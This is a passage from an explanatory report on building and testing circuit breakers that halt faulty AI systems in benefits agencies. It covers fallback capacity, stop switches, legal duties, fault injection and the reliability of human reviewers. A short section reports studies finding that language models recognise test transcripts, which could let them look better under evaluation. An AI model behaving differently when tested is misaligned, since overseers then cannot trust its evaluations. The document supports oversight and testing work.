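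Suspending only adverse decisions sends far fewer claims to staff. The system still recommends approvals, which go ahead, and staff decide the 2,400 recommended refusals without its help. That is below the capacity of 3,000, so no backlog forms. This result depends on several assumptions:

- Claims keep arriving at 10,000 a week, and nobody falls ill or leaves.
- A claim that the system would refuse takes staff no longer than any other.
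- The fault affects refusals, and the agency can tolerate any wrongful approvals in the meantime.
- Staff can make 3,000 unaided decisions in addition to signing off the recommended approvals.

The last assumption is the most doubtful. Suppose the same staff do both jobs, and in a full week they can make either 10,000 decisions with the tool or 3,000 without it. Signing 7,600 approvals would take 76 percent of their week, leaving time for only 720 unaided decisions.

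| What the agency suspends | Unaided decisions needed each week | Unaided decisions possible | Backlog after four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 10,000 | 3,000 | 28,000 |
| Refusals only | 2,400 | 3,000 | 0 |
| Refusals only, if each takes twice as long | 2,400 | 1,500 | 3,600 |
| Refusals only, if the same staff also sign approvals | 2,400 | 720 | 6,720 |
| Refusals only, if the fault makes the system refuse 80 percent | 8,000 | 3,000 | 20,000 |

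Holding refusals is much less disruptive than a full halt under most assumptions, but it can still create a backlog. It works worst when a fault produces a very large number of refusals, as happened with flags in the first version of HICO. The agency would then do better to return to an earlier version of its system, if it has one.

The backlog also remains after the halt ends. If overtime lets the agency decide an extra 1,000 claims a week once the system is running again, clearing a backlog of 28,000 claims takes 28 weeks, and clearing 6,720 takes about seven.

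Manual capacity tends to shrink because agencies often buy these systems to save staff time. An IT official at the US Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). At the Department of Veterans Affairs, officials said AI would not replace the people who process claims, but Democrats in Congress worried about staffing levels. One of the Democrats said some employees had reported incorrect information from the department's claims technology (Robles, 2026, *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say*).

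If the imagined agency's capacity fell from 3,000 to 2,000, even the simple version of the refusals-only plan would create a backlog of 1,600 claims in four weeks. Borrowing staff helps with some tasks. After the British cyber attack, the government moved 600 civil servants to the telephone lines, according to Bureau of AI. But deciding whether someone qualifies for a benefit takes much more training than answering calls. An agency can protect its capacity by having staff decide a few hundred claims unaided every week, which also keeps them in practice.

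### Automatic triggers and human orders

At the imagined agency, the faulty update causes 80 extra wrongful refusals every working day. If the alarm goes off on a Thursday afternoon and the only person who can approve a stop is away until Tuesday, the agency will wrongly refuse money to about 160 more people in the meantime.

An automatic trigger avoids the delay of waiting for a person to approve the response. It works best with a fast, clear signal, such as a sudden jump in daily refusals, and a response that is easy to reverse, such as holding letters. OMB accepts in a footnote to M-25-21 that some safety mechanisms must act immediately and that requiring human approval first would not be practicable.

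People are still necessary, because no monitor measures everything. A caseworker may notice that the system is using last year's income limit, or a court may rule that the agency has misread the law. A full halt should also normally require a human order, because someone has to judge whether the fallback is ready and whether halting would do more harm than the fault.

A circuit breaker can combine an automatic trigger with a human decision. When the weekly count reaches the limit, the agency's software immediately holds all refusals. A duty officer then has one working day to lift the hold, narrow it or extend it to a full halt. If the officer does nothing, the hold stays and the decision passes to someone more senior.

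The duty officer needs a deputy, and both need the authority to act without a minister's approval. OMB wants agencies to place decisions about AI risk at the lowest appropriate level, and encourages them to choose officials who are accountable for what the system is meant to achieve. These officials know the service well, but they may have promised savings that a stop would put at risk. At least one person outside their chain of command, such as the head of appeals, should therefore be able to order a stop on their own authority.

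The officer with the authority to stop the system needs protection, because stopping a sound system attracts much more blame than letting a faulty one run. Everyone can see the backlog after a stop and knows who caused it, but when a faulty system runs for another week, nobody yet knows who lost money.

Good decisions will also produce many mistaken stops. Suppose a one-day hold does as much harm as 20 wrongful refusals if the system is sound, and prevents 80 if it is faulty. By the same calculation as for payments, the officer should order a hold whenever the chance of a fault is above 20/(20 + 80), or 1 in 5. If the officer orders holds when the chance is just above 1 in 5, nearly four out of five will be mistaken, even though each was justified when it was ordered.

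The agency should put in writing that a mistaken stop cannot lead to discipline or a worse appraisal if the officer acted in good faith and recorded the reasons. A central budget, rather than the officer's own unit, should pay for the extra staff time. The officer should also have to record the reasons for *not* stopping the system after an alarm, because otherwise doing nothing will remain safer for the officer's career.

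### A switch outside the system

If the only way to stop an AI system is a button in its own software, a crash or cyber attack could disable the button too. The stop control belongs in the systems that send letters and make payments, which the agency should run separately from the AI system.

Switching off the model leaves its earlier output in the queue. If the agency produces 480 refusals a day and posts each letter two days later, about 960 letters are waiting at any moment. They will go out unless the circuit breaker holds them too.

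A circuit breaker can work like a railway air brake, in which air pressure holds the brakes off, so a burst pipe stops the train. The agency's letter system could send refusals only while an independent monitoring program renews its permission every hour. If the monitor crashes or the connection fails, the system holds the refusals. Regular payments should instead continue unless someone deliberately stops them.

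A system that acts by itself, for instance by changing records, needs a firmer cut-off. Telling a language model to stop works only if the model follows the instruction. The agency should be able to cancel the account that the system uses to access the agency's records.

Staff can't work unaided if the case files are inside the system they have just switched off. They need a recent copy of every open claim, the current rules, the forms and each person's last confirmed payment, all stored somewhere they can reach during an outage.

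The vendor may be slow to help with a fault, or may have caused it. *Medicaid for Millions in America Hinges on Deloitte-Run Systems Plagued by Errors* (Pradhan and Liss, 2024) describes systems that a vendor ran for state governments to determine eligibility for Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes. The systems produced notices with errors, sent paperwork to the wrong addresses and froze for hours at a time, and fixing a problem could take months. An agency that needs the vendor to switch off a faulty function could wait just as long.

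The contract can remove some of these obstacles. National Law Review's *AI Circuit Breakers in Legal Contracts* (2025), a law firm's note for businesses, warns that ordinary suspension and termination clauses are unlikely to be clear enough when an AI system goes wrong. It recommends agreeing on what triggers a stop, who may order it, who pays while it lasts, who finds the cause, whether the system returns to an earlier version, and what must happen before restart. A public body should add the right to stop the system immediately without first proving to the vendor that it is faulty, because a vendor that loses fees during a suspension has a reason to dispute the evidence.

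### Software breakers and market halts

In software, a circuit breaker is a component that protects a program when another program it calls fails. While the breaker is *closed*, requests pass through. After a set number of failures, it *opens* and blocks further requests, so the calling program stops waiting for replies and uses a fallback. Some seconds later, the breaker becomes *half-open* and lets a few requests through. It closes if they succeed and opens again if they fail.

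An agency can copy a software circuit breaker's three states, but it needs a different test for moving between them. A software breaker counts time-outs and error messages, and a wrongful refusal looks like a successful reply. A handful of trial requests would also reveal almost nothing. If the imagined agency put five claims through a system with the doubled error rate, there would be a 66 percent chance that none was wrongly refused. Those claims would also come from real people, so the agency should use archived claims or a shadow run for the half-open stage.

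Stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too far. In the United States, a 7 percent fall in the S&P 500 share index during the day normally pauses trading for 15 minutes, and a 20 percent fall ends it for the day. Agencies could usefully copy the fixed limits, the automatic trigger and the different levels of response. But an exchange knows prices immediately, while an agency learns its error rate days later. A pause also gives traders time to reconsider, but it doesn't fix a faulty model. A halt can do more harm at an agency because claimants may need money for food that day, while most investors can wait a day to sell shares.

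### What the law requires

The EU AI Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. A public authority that buys a system to assess eligibility for essential benefits is normally a deployer of a high-risk system.

*Article 14* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. The system must enable its overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to detect anomalies, disregard or reverse an output, and use a stop button or similar procedure to halt the system "in a safe state". The article does not define a safe state, and an agency could reasonably argue that it must include continued payments.

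The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the agency, as deployer, to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Under Article 26(5), the agency must also monitor the system. If it has reason to consider that using the system as instructed may present a risk as defined in the Act, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the national regulator) without undue delay. After a serious incident, it must inform the provider immediately, then the importer or distributor and the regulator.

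These duties don't apply yet. Under the amended text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, they begin on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include decisions on public benefits. A system already in use by then is covered only if its design later changes significantly, but providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A benefits system that an agency launched in 2025 and left largely unchanged could therefore run until August 2030 without being subject to Articles 14 and 26.

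OMB memorandum M-25-21 gave US federal agencies until April 2026 to put minimum practices in place for high-impact AI, with an exemption for pilots. It requires ongoing monitoring designed to detect unforeseen circumstances and changes to the system, its data or its context, with testing and periodic human review "where feasible". Agencies must have a plan to discontinue high-impact AI that does not perform at an appropriate level, and must "safely discontinue" any use that does not comply with the minimum practices. A fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm is required only "when practicable and consistent with existing agency practices".

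M-25-21 has two other large gaps. Its definition of AI excludes systems that follow only rules written by people, so such a federal system could accuse thousands of people of fraud without coming under these requirements. An agency's Chief AI Officer can also waive a requirement that would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". This could reward an agency for neglecting its fallback, because an agency that depends more on the system can more easily argue that stopping it is unacceptable. The officer must certify each waiver every year, report it to OMB and, in most cases, publish a summary.

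| Question | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| What error rate requires a stop? | Not specified | Not specified |
| Is a partial stop enough? | Unclear; Article 26(5) refers to suspending use of the system | Unclear; it refers to discontinuing "the AI functionality" |
| What happens to open cases? | Not specified beyond the "safe state" | Not specified beyond stopping "safely" |
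| How much fallback capacity is necessary? | Not specified | Not specified |
| Must anyone test the halt? | Neither article says so | No, though it encourages tests of risk measures for purchased AI |

Article 26(5) may not allow partial stops. If it does require an agency to suspend the whole system, holding only the refusals would not comply, and the imagined agency would have to plan for a backlog of 28,000. Until a court or the Commission settles the question, an agency should have a fallback that works during a full halt.

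The amended Act refers to forthcoming Commission guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26, while the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) covers the earlier question of which systems are high-risk. Problems with technical standards helped to delay the high-risk rules, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft European standard on human oversight published by Germany's standards institute, has sections on "Reaction timeframe", "Overload and conflict", "Safe state transition" and testing for automation bias, but no section heading mentions testing the halt. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the standard as primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, so an agency that buys a system may still have to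 work out its own fallback.

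## Testing the alarm and the halt with planted faults

Neither the AI Act's articles on oversight nor M-25-21 requires an agency to test its halt. But if the agency waits for a real fault, people will have lost money before it finds out whether the circuit breaker works. Engineers avoid this by planting faults in a system on purpose, which is called fault injection. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of language models that work together, explains that many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too unsafe to wait for in live use. Engineers can also repeat a planted fault to check a repair against the same failure.

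Netflix, the video service, routinely planted faults in its live systems. Its program Chaos Monkey shuts down randomly chosen virtual machines during working hours, which pushes engineers to design services that survive the loss. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) describes this practice in four steps. Engineers choose a measure of normal behaviour, predict that a fault will not change it, introduce the fault for some users, and compare them with a control group to try to disprove the prediction.

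An agency can't copy this exactly. Netflix counts how many videos people start each second, so it sees trouble almost at once, whereas wrongful decisions take days to measure. Netflix also hopes that users will notice nothing, while an agency testing its alarm needs it to go off on time. The agency might predict that the income check will raise an alarm by 9 a.m. the next day and that no refusal letter will go out after 9.05.

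### One test from start to finish

1. The team describes normal operation in numbers, such as 400 refusals a day.
2. It writes down which monitor should give the alarm, how soon, and what the circuit breaker should then do.
3. It decides how to remove the fault and what would end the test early, such as a wrong letter reaching a real claimant.
4. Someone outside the monitoring team plants the fault at a randomly chosen time.
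5. An observer records when the fault began, when the alarm went off, when the halt took effect and when the last wrong output left the system.
6. The team removes the fault and checks that the numbers from step 1 have returned to normal.
7. It repairs whatever failed and plants the same fault again.

Software engineers call the precautions in step 3 a rollback plan and a limit on the "blast radius", according to a 2024 review of the field, also titled *Chaos Engineering*.

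### Seven faults to start with

Each planted fault needs an obvious version, to check that the monitor works at all, and a version that is harder to detect, to find out where the monitor stops working.

| Fault | How to plant it | What should detect it | A harder version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing data feed | Remove the tax office's earnings file | Input checks, within hours | Send last week's file again, so that no field is empty |
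| Changed units | Replace weekly earnings with monthly ones | The daily check of median income | Change them for only 5 percent of claimants |
| Wrong threshold after a release | Load last year's income limit | The daily refusal count, then the reference sample | Apply the old limit to one type of household |
| Shifted population | Add claims from self-employed people | Input checks on the mix of claimants | Raise their share by one percentage point a week |
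| Errors against one group | Turn some correct approvals for that group into refusals | The group's own alarm | Add as many wrongful approvals, so that total refusals stay the same |
| Invented reasons in generated text | Add a reason to draft letters that the case file does not support | The checking model, then expert readers | Use a reason that is true of most refused claimants |
| Silent vendor update | Connect the system to another version of the model | The nightly rerun of 500 archived claims | Send only a sixth of requests to the other version |

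The imagined agency would probably miss the harder version of the units fault. If 5 percent of claimants appear to earn four times their real earnings, the median hardly moves, even though 500 people a week have the wrong income on file. Counting the claimants whose earnings have quadrupled since last month would reveal the fault the next morning.

The last row imitates a real incident. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that affected 16 percent of requests to one Claude model at their peak and went undetected for weeks. Suppose a nightly rerun of the agency's 500 archived cases usually alters 5 recommendations, and a full change of model alters 30. If only 16 percent of requests reach the changed model, the expected number is 9. An unchanged system produces 9 or more on about one night in 15,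 so a single night's rerun would not be enough to establish that the model had changed.

Vendor changes seem common enough to deserve regular tests. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, planted 58 changes of graded size in each of five language models. Their detector, which compares the probabilities a model assigns to its first output token (a word or part of one), picked up changes as small as one step of further training. They then watched 189 live connections to commercial models for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 a year per connection. None of the providers they contacted confirmed a particular change, so some of the 37 may be false alarms. Only 23 percent of the connections they surveyed supplied the probabilities the method needs. The 2026 paper's alternative uses only the model's output. It looks for prompts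 on which the model is almost evenly divided between two answers, because even a small change to the model can change which answer it gives.

### What planted faults reveal about detectors

Researchers plant changes in data to compare drift detectors, programs that look for a change in a stream of cases. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, used census records on income to simulate 30 days of monitoring, with and without a gradual rise in people's ages. When the data did not change, a widely used index gave an alarm on 29 of the 30 days with 100 records a day, but on fewer than 2 days with 200. Another detector gave almost no false alarms but missed nearly every planted change. An agency that judged detectors only by their false alarms could easily have chosen that one.

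Detectors should have the same false-alarm rate before they are compared. *What Changed?* (2026) adjusted several detectors to try to eliminate alarms on unchanged data. Two common ones gave false alarms at every setting tested. A third gave none only at a setting where it also missed every planted change in one of the test datasets.

Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, tested 14 detectors on seven real datasets. They found gradual changes harder to detect than sudden ones. One detector that looked only at input data ranked first at detecting sudden changes in the order of the input fields, but averaged 13th out of 14 when the inputs stayed the same and the correct answers changed. A new court ruling on who qualifies for a benefit would cause that second kind of change, so input checks can't replace the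 reference sample. The exact rankings may not carry over to an agency, because the researchers assumed that the correct answer arrived immediately after each prediction.

The same approach can find the point where a monitor fails. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) altered the recorded outcomes in an online retailer's data but not the inputs, and made a strong and a weak version of each change. The agency could likewise plant error rates of 8, 6 and 5 percent and publish the smallest rise its alarm reliably detects.

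### When silence is not a failure

The alarm on the weekly reference sample is harder to test because it depends on chance. If the team doubles the error rate for one week, an alarm set at 17 errors has only a 43 percent chance of going off, even if everything works. One silent week therefore doesn't show that the alarm is broken. Over four weeks at the doubled rate, the chance that it goes off at least once rises to 89 percent.

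It helps to test the alarm's connections and its sensitivity separately. To test the connections, the team enters a count of 30 errors and checks whether the duty officer gets the message. To test the sensitivity, it can use the past year's 10,400 expert-checked claims. A program adds errors to these claims until the error rate is 8 percent. It then draws 200 claims at random, compares their error count with the alarm limit, and repeats the draw and comparison 1,000 times. The alarm should go off in about 430 of the runs. If it goes off in 300, someone has probably set the limit wrongly or changed how the software counts errors.

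### Where to plant them

| Place | What it can prove | What it leaves open | How to protect real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of old claims | Whether monitors detect a fault, over hundreds of runs | Whether anyone receives the alarm, and whether the halt works | Keep the output away from live records |
| Parallel copy of the service | Whether the whole chain works, from the fault to the letter queue | Differences between the copy and the live service | Disconnect the printer and the payment system |
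| Synthetic claimants in the live system | What the real software and staff do with a known case | Effects on the full caseload | Block payments and use reserved identity numbers |
| Real halt of one office or case type | Whether the switch, the staff and the fallback work in practice | Whether the agency could cope with a full halt | Stop a sound system, briefly, with extra staff ready |

Replay makes it practical to run many tests. Cerqueira and colleagues shuffle the old records to remove any changes already in them, start the planted fault at a random point and repeat this 50 times. Shuffling also removes seasonal patterns and Monday peaks, which cause many false alarms in practice, so an agency should also replay some data in its original order. This is possible only if the agency saved what the system received at the time. Ghosh and colleagues describe how the exercise app HeartSteps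 used estimates when step counts arrived late. The real counts later overwrote the estimates, which had not been recorded elsewhere, so researchers could no longer reconstruct the decisions based on them.

The team can use a parallel copy to test the halt itself. They can place 50 marked refusals at different stages, some newly scored, some awaiting a signature and some already at the printer, and see which ones the circuit breaker stops. But a copy is never identical to the live service. The hold on letters might work in the copy because an engineer switched it on there and forgot to do so in the live service. For this reason, Basiri and colleagues argue for testing in the live system.

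The principles of chaos engineering also call for keeping side effects small, according to *Maximizing Error Injection Realism for Chaos Engineering with System Calls* (2020). Netflix limits the risk by testing a fault on a small share of its users, who might have their viewing interrupted. That approach isn't enough for a benefits agency, because wrongly refusing 20 real claimants instead of 800 would still be indefensible. In the live system, the agency should therefore plant faults only in synthetic claims.

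American auditors already use synthetic claimants. *Patient Protection And Affordable Care Act* (2025), from GAO, Congress's audit office, reports that the federal health insurance marketplace approved subsidised cover for nearly all of GAO's fictitious applicants. Healthcare Dive reported that the marketplace approved 19 out of 20 for 2025, and that 18 still had cover that September, at a cost of about $10,000 a month. GAO warns that the results cannot be generalised to everyone enrolled. They show that particular kinds of false application can be approved, but not how many real applications are fraudulent.

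GAO was looking for wrongful approvals. A benefits agency should also test for wrongful refusals by submitting claims from fictitious people who clearly qualify. These claims are especially useful for finding rare faults. If the system mishandles a type of pension that appears in one claim in 5,000, the weekly sample will nearly always miss the fault, but a fictitious claimant with that pension could expose it within days. The agency must keep the fictitious claims out of its statistics and training data, and cancel them afterwards.

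The team can test a real halt without planting a fault, by stopping a working system and checking whether the work moves to the fallback. Suppose the imagined agency has 20 equal offices, each with 100 claims and 20 refusals a day, and staff in each office can decide 30 claims a day unaided. Holding one office's refusals for a day gives its staff 20 claims to decide, which they can finish that day. Stopping the system completely in that office gives them 100 and leaves 70 waiting, so the agency should lend the office extra staff. That help makes the test easier than a real halt of all 20 offices, when no office would have staff to lend.

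### What to measure

| Measure | How to calculate it | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Share detected | Faults that caused an alarm before the deadline, divided by all faults planted | Counting two alarms for one fault as two detections |
| Detection delay | Time from the start of the fault to the first alarm | Ignoring the faults that nobody detected |
| Time from alarm to halt | Time from the alarm until the last affected step stops | Stopping the clock when someone presses the button |
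| Cases escaping after the halt | Wrong decisions that take effect after the halt begins | Forgetting letters already at the printer |
| False alarms | Alarms with no fault, per year of normal running | Testing only on days with a fault |
| Backlog | Claims waiting when the halt ends, minus the usual number | Leaving out claims that nobody has opened |
| Completeness of the restart | Share of affected claims that end up with exactly one valid decision | Checking for lost claims but not for double decisions |

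The alarm's deadline should depend on how much harm the agency will accept. If it will accept no more than 400 extra wrongful decisions from a doubled error rate, the alarm must sound within one week. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) counts the first alarm within such a period as a detection, later alarms in that period as repeats, and any alarm outside it as false. For gradual faults, Cerqueira and colleagues measure the permitted delay from the end of the change. That allows too much time for an agency, because people lose money from the start of the change.

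The average delay can make a poor alarm look good because it leaves out the faults the alarm missed. If an alarm detects 5 faults out of 20 within a day and misses the other 15, its average delay is less than a day. Some test days should also have no fault, because otherwise an alarm that goes off every day would appear perfect. Kaur (2026) similarly argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a safety test provides no evidence if it gives the same result for safe and unsafe AI models, however often the test succeeds.

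The longer it takes to halt the system after an alarm, the more people are harmed. At 80 extra wrongful refusals a day, taking four hours to arrange a halt affects about 40 more people.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the agency plants 20 faults and detects them all. If the true miss rate is $m$, the chance of detecting all $n$ faults is $(1-m)^n$. The highest miss rate compatible with a clean record, at 95 percent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

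$$m = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.14$$

So an alarm that misses up to 14 percent of such faults could still have detected 20 out of 20. A quick approximation for larger numbers is to divide 3 by the number of tests. To find the number of tests needed to show a reliability of $r$, one turns the formula round:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln r}$$

| Reliability to show | Tests needed with no misses | Tests needed with one miss |
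|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

The agency has to choose the number of tests beforehand. If it adds more after each miss until the total looks acceptable, the confidence level no longer holds.

Passing is harder than it looks from the table. An alarm that is exactly 95 percent reliable has only a 5 percent chance of detecting all 59 faults. To have an 80 percent chance of passing, it must be about 99.6 percent reliable. An alarm that misses one fault in 59 may therefore still be good, but the agency has not yet shown that it is at least 95 percent reliable.

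The tests also have to be independent. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a paper on laser sensors for cars, uses the same formula and counts only independent units, so a whole recorded sequence may count as one. If the imagined agency removes the same earnings file from the same Tuesday's claims 59 times, it has in effect run one test. It needs to vary the faults, weeks and claims. The faults should also resemble those it expects in practice, because results from obvious faults are weak evidence about subtle ones.

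### From alarm to halt

A detected fault still does harm if nobody stops it. If the alarm goes off for 90 percent of faults, staff act on 80 percent of alarms and the switch works 95 percent of the time, the whole chain works for

$$0.90 \times 0.80 \times 0.95 = 0.684$$

or about 68 percent of faults, assuming that the three steps succeed or fail independently. Staff are the weakest part. Raising their share from 80 to 95 percent would bring the total to 81 percent, whereas improving the switch from 95 to 99 percent would bring it only to 71. If the alarm triggers the hold automatically, the total is 85.5 percent.

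The steps are often not independent. A subtle fault may be less likely to set off the alarm, and staff may be more likely to dismiss the weak alarm it produces. Suppose half of all faults are obvious. They always set off the alarm, and staff act on it 95 percent of the time. The other half are subtle. They set off the alarm 80 percent of the time, and staff act on it 65 percent of the time. The simple averages are still 90 percent for the alarm and 80 percent for action, and the overall result of 70 percent is close to the earlier one. But the chain stops 90 percent of the obvious faults and only 49 percent of the subtle ones.

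A shared cause can disable several steps together. Ghosh and colleagues report that in a pilot of MiWaves, an app to help people use less cannabis, the decision algorithm and the software that delivered its messages competed for memory on the same machine until both crashed. If an agency's alarm and stop switch share a server, both may do well in separate tests but fail when the server does. Multiplying the separate test results would then greatly overstate the chance that both work.

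A monitor and its backup that each miss 10 percent of faults would together miss 1 percent if their failures were unrelated, but could miss up to 10 percent if both relied on the same faulty data.

The remedy is to test the whole chain at once, from the planted fault to the last letter. These tests are slow, so the agency can run only a few. If 14 out of 20 succeed, the 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate runs from 48 to 85 percent. The agency can use hundreds of replays to measure the alarm precisely, and a few full tests to look for failures that involve several steps.

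### Who runs the tests, and how often

The people who built the monitors shouldn't choose the faults, because they are likely to think of the ones their monitors can detect. An internal auditor or engineers from another agency could choose them, with help from someone who knows the system well enough to plant them safely. The *Chaos Day Playbook*, a guide by the contractor Equal Experts, suggests starting with one or two teams and having a few of their most experienced engineers design and run the tests. *Chaos!* (Prewer, 2018) describes the firm's "Chaos Day" at a large government department with around 50 digital teams, whose services all ran on one platform.

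An agency that depends on a vendor's model can't prevent an outage or a silent update by the vendor, but it can test whether its own monitors detect them and whether its staff can carry on. Equal Experts advises against concentrating on failures outside the team's control, such as an outage at a cloud provider, because they teach little, but this is poor advice for such an agency.

Some surprise is necessary, since people who know that a fault will arrive at ten o'clock will be watching for it. Yet Equal Experts wants the whole team at a planning session at least two weeks beforehand, which helps everyone learn. The agency can do both if the team draws up a long list of faults together and the people planting them secretly choose which to use and when. One person, the controller, keeps a record of every planted fault. When an alarm goes off that doesn't match the record, the controller ends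 the test and the agency treats the fault as real. (Planted errors can also test whether individual caseworkers notice a bad recommendation.)

Basiri and colleagues say that confidence in past experiments falls as engineers change the system, which Netflix's engineers did hundreds of times a day. Netflix therefore ran Chaos Monkey throughout the working week and simulated the loss of a whole data-centre region once a month. A benefits agency might replay its standard faults every night, run the full list in the parallel copy before each release, and test the halt in a different office twice a year. After a major release, it has to restart its count towards 59 successes, because the earlier ones came from a different system.

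Even software firms may be more cautious than the theory recommends. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), a review of industry practice, found surprisingly few sources that stressed experiments in live systems. An agency has good reason to begin with replay and a parallel copy, as long as it eventually tests the real switch.

### Models that recognise a test

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) tested how well 12 language models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given a random transcript of each kind, the models rated the test as more test-like between 76 and 89 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Each company's newer models did better than its older ones. The study measured whether models could recognise a test when asked, not whether they behaved differently as a result. But according to *Evaluation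 Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator has already declined to assess one leading model's alignment because the model so often said that it was being tested.

If a model recognizes synthetic claimants or test questions to a chatbot and handles them more carefully, it will look better than it is. This matters little when the planted fault is a missing data feed, because that tests the monitor. A claimant called John Test who lives at 1 Sample Street would be easy to spot. The agency can base synthetic claims on real ones with the identities changed, mix them with ordinary work and keep the marker identifying them where the model can't read it. It should also compare the results with those for real claims of similar difficulty. If the model makes errors in 1 percent of the synthetic claims and 4 percent of the real ones, the synthetic claims are not a fair test.

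### Faults nobody thought of

The main objection to planted faults is that they resemble only the failures someone imagined. A record of 59 out of 59 applies to the kinds of fault on the list, and the next real fault may be of another kind. In the MiWaves pilot, the developers found that the algorithm was getting the time of day wrong. A team listing plausible faults could easily have left that out.

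Past incidents are a good source of faults that nobody on the team would have imagined. An agency can plant faults from its own incidents, as well as Michigan's unanswered questionnaires and averaged wages. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) does this on a larger scale for language models that use outside tools. It bases its planted faults on incidents from 1,774 software projects and varies whether a fault is permanent, brief or intermittent. Because people report only some faults publicly, the paper describes the result as a stress test, not a certificate of reliability.

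The agency can also plant wrongful decisions directly, instead of planting a fault that causes them. The alarm on the reference sample responds to the number of wrongful decisions, whatever caused them. If it detects an error rate of 8 percent when a program changes decisions at random, it should also detect an unforeseen bug that has the same effect on the overall rate. This test doesn't show whether the alarm would detect a fault that affects a small group, or one that the experts can't see in the file.

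A program can also create faults by picking a random field and delaying, deleting or multiplying its values, so nobody has to decide which combinations seem likely. Most of these faults will be harmless or obvious, but small ones deserve attention. Basiri and colleagues cite a study in which 92 percent of catastrophic failures came from mishandling errors that were not fatal in themselves. Welfare advisers and appeal judges could suggest further faults, since they see the mistakes that the agency misses.

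The list will still be incomplete, but the agency can estimate how much it covers. Suppose 10 real faults come to light over two years, and 6 of them resemble faults already on the list. If the alarm detects 95 percent of listed faults and none of the others, it detects 57 percent overall. The true figure could be lower, because the 10 exclude faults that nobody has noticed.

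## Testing the people who review and stop the system

A caseworker who reviews recommendations and a duty officer who can order a halt are both parts of the circuit breaker. Like the software, they make mistakes, and the agency can measure how often. Few agencies measure this, although staff may well be the least reliable part of the process between an alarm and a halt. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to disregard a wrong output, but complying with it doesn't show how often they do.

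Staff have two tasks. The first is to catch a wrong recommendation in a single claim, which requires a caseworker to read the file and reject the system's recommendation. The second is to recognise that the whole system has gone wrong, and for that someone has to compare many claims and then act on a suspicion. Suppose the imagined agency has 100 caseworkers and a fault adds 400 wrong recommendations a week, or about four per caseworker. If staff catch six in ten, each makes two or three more corrections than usual, which nobody would find remarkable. The agency as a whole makes about 240 extra corrections, but only someone who collects them all would see the pattern.

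### Green's case against human oversight

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, guidance documents, court rulings and manuals. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 stress that staff keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that none of these approaches works.

An agency can escape a restriction on solely automated decisions by adding a person who approves everything. Discretion helps only if people override the right cases, and most of the research that Green reviewed found that they don't. Judges in several parts of the United States often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates. Police in London judged three times as many facial-recognition matches to be correct as actually were. None of the policies that call for meaningful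 oversight define it, and the usual ways of trying to achieve it have worked poorly in experiments. Explanations can make people trust wrong advice more, and automation bias persists even after training and instructions to check the system's output.

Green's second argument is that these policies shield flawed tools from criticism. Officials can answer any objection by pointing to the person who makes the final decision, and that person takes the blame when something goes wrong. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial-recognition match, the vendors and the police chief blamed the investigators. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green writes that if a tool needs frequent overrides, the agency should improve it or stop using it. He would require agencies to publish evidence that their proposed form of oversight works, and to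 win public approval before they use the tool.

The second argument depends on the first, because a reviewer who reliably catches errors is a real safeguard. An agency can test whether its own reviewers can do this. Green also writes only about human judgement on individual decisions, so his evidence gives little indication of whether a duty officer would halt a failing system.

### Wrong risk scores in Allegheny County

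Green acknowledges one contrary finding, from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff on a child-protection hotline decide which calls to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses administrative records to score each referral from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk of foster care was 18 or higher, the screen displayed a "mandatory" flag, and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

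The county later discovered a software fault. Database queries had wrongly returned zeros for some of the model's inputs, so staff had seen wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones shown to staff. They published two studies with the main title *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, a 2020 paper and a longer analysis with Fogliato as first author. The longer study covers 10,946 referrals up to December 2017 in which staff had a choice.

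| Score on the screen | Referrals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | 5,836 | 53% |
| Correct | 2,458 | 22% |
| Too high | 2,652 | 24% |

Many of the errors were small, and some arose because information about a family changed after the call. But 1,958 of the 2,849 referrals that should have had a mandatory flag did not have one. Staff investigated roughly 77 percent of these, about the same rate as for referrals with a flag.

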